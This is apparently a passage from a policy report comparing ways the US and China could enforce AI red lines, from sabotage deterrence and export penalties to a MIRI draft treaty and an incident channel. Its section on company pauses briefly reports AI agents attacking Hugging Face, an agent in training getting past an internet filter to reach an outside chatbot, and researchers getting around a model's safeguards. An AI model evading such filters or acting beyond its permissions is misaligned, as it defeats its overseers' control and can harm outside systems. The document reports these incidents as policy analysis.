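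### Disabling a rival's project

Sabotage is the threat that needs the least trust. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, describes a form of deterrence based on it. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would disable the project. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

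A rival would begin by spying on the project and might then secretly corrupt its training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centres or their power supply with cyberweapons, and finally bomb them. It could do all this without a treaty or anyone's permission. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a moratorium could work without such a threat, because armed forces want the abilities it would prohibit and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

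Whether a state would carry out the threat depends on what it thinks it would lose by waiting. Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that a state with sole control of superintelligence could completely dominate its rivals, and that Russia, for example, would not be reassured by American promises to use it peacefully. A leader who believed this might well order an attack, but one who expected the rival to gain only a richer economy and better software would probably not risk a war over it.

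Critics doubt that states could observe a rival's progress well enough to know when to act. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that reliable observation is harder than the plan assumes. A satellite can find a data centre but not a better algorithm. A state might therefore miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

The threshold for action is also unclear. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the plan's red lines as unclear and impossible to monitor, and questions whether sabotage could stop progress. Hendrycks and Khoja focus on "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research, as distinct from today's AI-assisted research. That threshold is clearer but harder to observe, because a laboratory that let AI run all of its research could use the same buildings and about as much electricity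 as one where people still made the decisions.

Escalation is the most serious danger. Developers save copies of a model while it trains, so sabotaging one run may delay them by only a few weeks, and the attacker would have to strike repeatedly. If each attack had an independent 5% chance of starting a war, ten attacks would have about a 40% chance. Hendrycks and colleagues would reduce the danger by making the steps of escalation clear in advance, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see more of what happens inside them. These precautions are sensible, but letting rivals see inside data centres requires much of the cooperation that sabotage was supposed to make unnecessary.

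The plan also covers only a small part of the red lines. No government is likely to bomb a data centre over a model that could help someone make a nerve agent.

### Cutting off chips, computing and trade

Economic penalties are less dangerous, and a government can impose them alone. After finding a violation, the US government could name the companies responsible and stop licensing chip sales or computing rentals to them. The officials who run export controls could do this without a new agency.

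Current US export rules weaken the threat, because a penalty already in force can't deter a violation. Washington would first have to give Chinese companies access to something it could later take away. Rented computing would be better for this than chips. A chip delivered to Shanghai keeps working after relations break down, but a data centre operator in Malaysia can close a Chinese customer's account the same day. China might use the rented chips to catch up, but the operator could watch for very large training runs, the kind an agreement would be most likely to limit.

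Cutting off access to AI markets is a less useful penalty for the US and China. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China, so Beijing can't threaten to expel them. Washington could ban Chinese open models, but Americans would still have the copies they had already downloaded.

China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for powerful magnets and many electronic parts. It refines about 90% of the world's supply. In October 2025 it announced broad new export controls on them, less than two weeks after Washington introduced the Affiliates Rule on blacklisted companies. The two governments later suspended both measures. After that exchange, Beijing might reasonably expect to bargain away any trade penalty Washington threatened over AI. But rare earths also give China one of its few ways to punish an American violation.

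The government imposing a trade penalty also has to resist its own exporters, who lose sales. One answer is to make the penalty automatic, so that licences lapse after a finding of violation unless officials renew them. The WTO already treats sanctions in a similar way. An automatic penalty would raise *w*, though a president determined to make a deal could probably still get around it.

Economic penalties would work better on countries that depend on imported chips than on China. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", a non-proliferation regime built on existing chip controls, to back up an international AI agency. Under the "Chips for Peace" plan, published in Lawfare, the United States and its democratic allies would regulate their own frontier AI and, as a reward, share the benefits of safe systems with countries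 that would otherwise miss out. A country with no chip factories would have good reason to accept the offer. China makes its own chips and will have less need for foreign ones if its own improve.

### Laws that bind companies

If the US and China passed matching laws, neither country would need to punish the other. Congress and China's legislature would ban the same acts, such as training a model above a set size without a licence, and each would authorize an agency to inspect and punish. Regulators usually want to punish a company that defies them, so *w* would be high.

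Washington has shown that it can act quickly against an AI company. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes the 24 hours before the June order on Anthropic's models. Amazon's security researchers reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. The Commerce Department then required a licence to provide the models to any foreigner, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*.

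But Anthropic said the order gave no specific details about the security concern. Chinese officials could hardly rely on a rule that the company could not identify. Rasser wants Congress to create an agency to review the security of AI models, with legal powers designed for emergencies. If that agency also published its reasons, Chinese officials could at least see which rule the agency had enforced.

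An American law would be hard to pass and hard to repeal. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If they all voted together, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, the delaying tactic that can block most bills. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives. A later majority that wanted to repeal the law would also need 60 Senate votes to end a filibuster.

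A president can weaken a law by not enforcing it. Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the US market, but Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement. A law on red lines could make this harder by letting US states or rival companies sue. It could also require the regulator to publish inspection results regularly, so that Beijing would notice if inspections stopped.

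The US Constitution may rule out some limits on AI. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment's protection of speech probably covers algorithms but not model weights. They regard government classification of AI research as a prior restraint, an order that blocks speech before it happens, which American courts rarely allow. A licence requirement for large training runs might therefore survive in court more easily than a ban on publishing research into self-improvement.

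China's government could pass a law much more quickly, but no independent court could make the Communist Party obey it. Laws in either country might also leave out military laboratories. Matching laws are therefore best suited to commercial products and accidents at companies, which account for all the serious incidents known so far.

### A US-led body that includes China

Each government would want some assurance that the other was enforcing its laws. In May 2026, as Trump arrived in Beijing, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, Chris Lehane, suggested a US-led global body with China as a member. It could resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, he told reporters, and governments could build it by linking the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation with AI safety institutes elsewhere, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the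 U.S.*

OpenAI returned to the idea in September, before the UN General Assembly. It called for American leadership, including on standards for AI that improves itself (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*; Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*). OpenAI would have to obey these standards, so it has an interest in how strict they are and whether its foreign competitors face them too.

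A network of linked institutes could compare test results and agree on what counts as a failure, but it couldn't punish anyone. Even the International Atomic Energy Agency has to refer serious violations to the UN Security Council, where both the United States and China have a veto. After a breach, the network could publish what it knew and leave any penalty to its members.

China may refuse to join a US-led body, especially as it is promoting its own in Shanghai. One hopeful precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which President Eisenhower proposed in 1953 and China joined in 1984. The American government may be just as much of a problem. In May, it was unclear whether the Trump administration wanted China to help set global guidelines. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, thought the two countries could agree on cyber standards against "rogue actors", but he expected the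 results to be "a little bit limited" because each country still had to protect itself from the other.

### Stopping together and resuming together

Suppose both governments suspended training above some limit, and each monitored the other by whatever means it trusted. If one found signs of a breach, it would give notice, wait a few days for an explanation and then let its own companies resume training. Only that government would have to act, and its companies would probably welcome the decision, so *w* is close to 1 in this case.

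The difficulty lies in *L*, because a rival's decision to resume hurts the violator only if the violator preferred the pause to a race. A government that always wanted to race loses only the head start it hoped to keep. Mutual suspension can therefore protect a deal only if both governments want it.

Retaliating in kind also works badly for the most dangerous red lines. If China built a system that could copy itself without permission, Americans would be no safer if their own companies built one too. Negotiators could instead have both countries suspend an earlier step, such as training runs above a certain size. Either side could then respond to a violation by resuming those runs, without crossing the red line itself.

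False alarms could end the pause by mistake. If each monthly review had a 2% chance of a false alarm, and any alarm ended the pause for good, the pause would have only a 62% chance of lasting two years. The governments could reduce this danger by agreeing to resume the pause once the accused side had explained itself. But a government that no longer wanted the pause could also invent an alarm, so each side would want to see the other's evidence.

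### What companies did under similar pressure

AI companies have publicly faced a similar choice about whether to stop while others continue. Anthropic, founded by people who worried about AI safety, had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise, and under its new policy it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

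Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some work later that year without asking rivals to do the same. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI imposed a two-week pause on the training that prepares its latest models for release and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

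OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in training got past an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). This time the pause covered all other training of its most capable models, and any testing or use of them with tools. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

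These pauses show that restraint is possible despite competition. But each followed an accident that had embarrassed the company and might have exposed it to lawsuits, and the August pauses delayed work by only weeks. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after it lifted the hold on its largest run. The September pause didn't stop competitors either. Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, within a week, 9to5Google reported in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026).

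In July, more than 1,300 people at frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the same think tank, proposes a milder kind of pause. Governments would define when automated research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that passed that point would get incentives to move resources from its riskiest research into safety work or into spreading existing AI. It would still have products to sell, so restraint would cost it less. Fist and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of pacing research this way would outweigh the drawbacks, and they want to avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.

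Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators on its own, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Neither company committed to slowing down alone. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together and said Meta had already delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

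Companies accept outsiders in their buildings and short pauses after accidents, but they want rivals to share any longer slowdown. States would probably behave similarly. The US and China would find an agreement easier in one respect, because there are only two of them, whereas any one of half a dozen companies could spoil an industry pause. Companies may also break competition law if they agree to slow down.

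In other respects, states have a harder task than companies. Nobody can force both governments to stop the way a government can force a whole industry to stop. A state that falls behind may fear for its survival, whereas a company loses customers. Companies also admitted their accidents partly because victims or journalists might have exposed them, and a secret military project is much less likely to be exposed.

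### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's technical governance team, combines most of these penalties in one text. It proposes a halt that could last decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all countries and would at first be the only members of its executive council. A technical body would run the monitoring.

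The draft sets limits by training compute:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of existing models above 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10²² operations | Free |
| Groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

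These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the maximum, and GPT-6 Astra took about 100 times as much if Colville's estimate is right. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of full speed would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations but only 18 days to reach 10²², so an unmonitored group that size could still break the rule on approval. The draft would also ban research that makes AI more capable or undermines monitoring, because better algorithms would otherwise make the limits less effective.

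A government that suspected a breach would complain to the accused country, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation didn't satisfy the complaining government, the council could order an inspection, and the accused country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware.

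This procedure could work well against a third country. It is much weaker against the United States and China because the council acts only by consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The Soviet Union had much the same protection under the Biological Weapons Convention.

Scher and colleagues partly compensate for this by having each power run its own monitoring and receive all of the technical body's information. As a last resort, a country with credible evidence could also take Protective Actions without the council's approval, and the council would review them afterwards. Other members would promise not to retaliate if the actions were measured. So if Washington or Beijing were the violator, the treaty would rely on the threat of sabotage, but with better information and agreed limits on the use of force, which answers some of the criticism of MAIM. It is still hard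 to believe that a nuclear power would accept an attack on its soil because it had promised not to retaliate.

A country that wanted to leave the agreement would also have to give 12 months' notice and, before it left, hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its most advanced chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that barriers to leaving are hard to enforce, since sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They suggest that the United States and China could install switches that let either permanently shut down the other's monitored chips. These switches would make the threat of a penalty very believable, but they would also be tempting to use as weapons in a crisis over Taiwan.

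MIRI admits that governments don't yet have the political will for its draft agreement and that the agreement would give up the American lead in AI. It argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction should persuade leaders to accept these drawbacks. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) start instead from AI's potential to make a state much more powerful. Someone who accepts that potential but doubts the danger of extinction will think MIRI's draft gives up a great deal for very little.

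The legal scholars Craig Martin and Michael Kelly propose limits closer to ordinary regulation. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. Their second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues that constraints on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI can be verified, reported and independently audited.

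If Martin and Kelly are right about the incentives, audits could provide most of the enforcement, because each government would mainly need reassurance that the other was complying. MIRI's draft assumes that some states will be tempted to cheat, and it provides for the use of force. Hoffman and colleagues' review of past treaties is a reason not to rely on audits alone. But Martin and Kelly's approach would be much easier to try first, and even if it failed, each government would have learned more from the audits about what the other was doing.

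### Building up from the incident channel

The table orders the mechanisms from the least trust needed to the most.

| Mechanism | Trust needed between the powers | Who acts after a breach | Would they still want to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Almost none | The rival's spies and armed forces | Only if they fear domination more than war |
| Loss of chips, computing or trade | Little | Export and trade officials | Perhaps, but their own exporters will object |
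| Matching national laws | Some, because each relies on the other's regulators | Each country's own regulators | Yes for companies, doubtful for state projects |
| Shared body | Some, because members exchange tests and findings | Member governments | It depends on the penalty they choose |
| Mutual suspension | A lot, because each gives up progress first | The injured government | Almost certainly |
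| MIRI's draft treaty | The most, because inspectors enter each other's sites | The council, or either power alone | The accused power can block the council |

The United States and China could threaten sabotage or trade penalties without any agreement. They could build some of the other deterrents gradually from the incident channel they agreed on in September.

The US and Chinese governments would first have to decide which officials take each other's calls. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that neither country has a fully mature system for governing frontier AI, and suggests that this may limit the dialogue sooner than mistrust does. A small penalty would be enough at this stage. For example, if one government hid an incident, the other could stop sharing test results until it received an explanation.

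The Institute for Progress recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI abilities and to prepare verification methods. National AI institutes could do some of this work together, which would create part of Lehane's proposed body without any argument about who leads it.

The two governments could then agree that a company must stop the work that caused a serious incident until it has shown specialists from both countries how it fixed the problem. This would be mutual suspension on a small scale. OpenAI has already stopped work after incidents without any such rule, so a company can withstand such a pause. If an American company refused to stop, Beijing could release Chinese companies from the same duty. Each government would learn whether the other kept its word while risking only a few weeks of one company's work.

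National laws could later make these stops compulsory. Wiblin sees signs that large majorities in Congress might support mandatory incident reports, whistleblower protection and "kill switches". Limits on training would come after that, and China could perhaps lose access to rented computing if it broke them. These limits would be the first step to set either country back much in the race, so they would be the first real test of whether the penalties worked.
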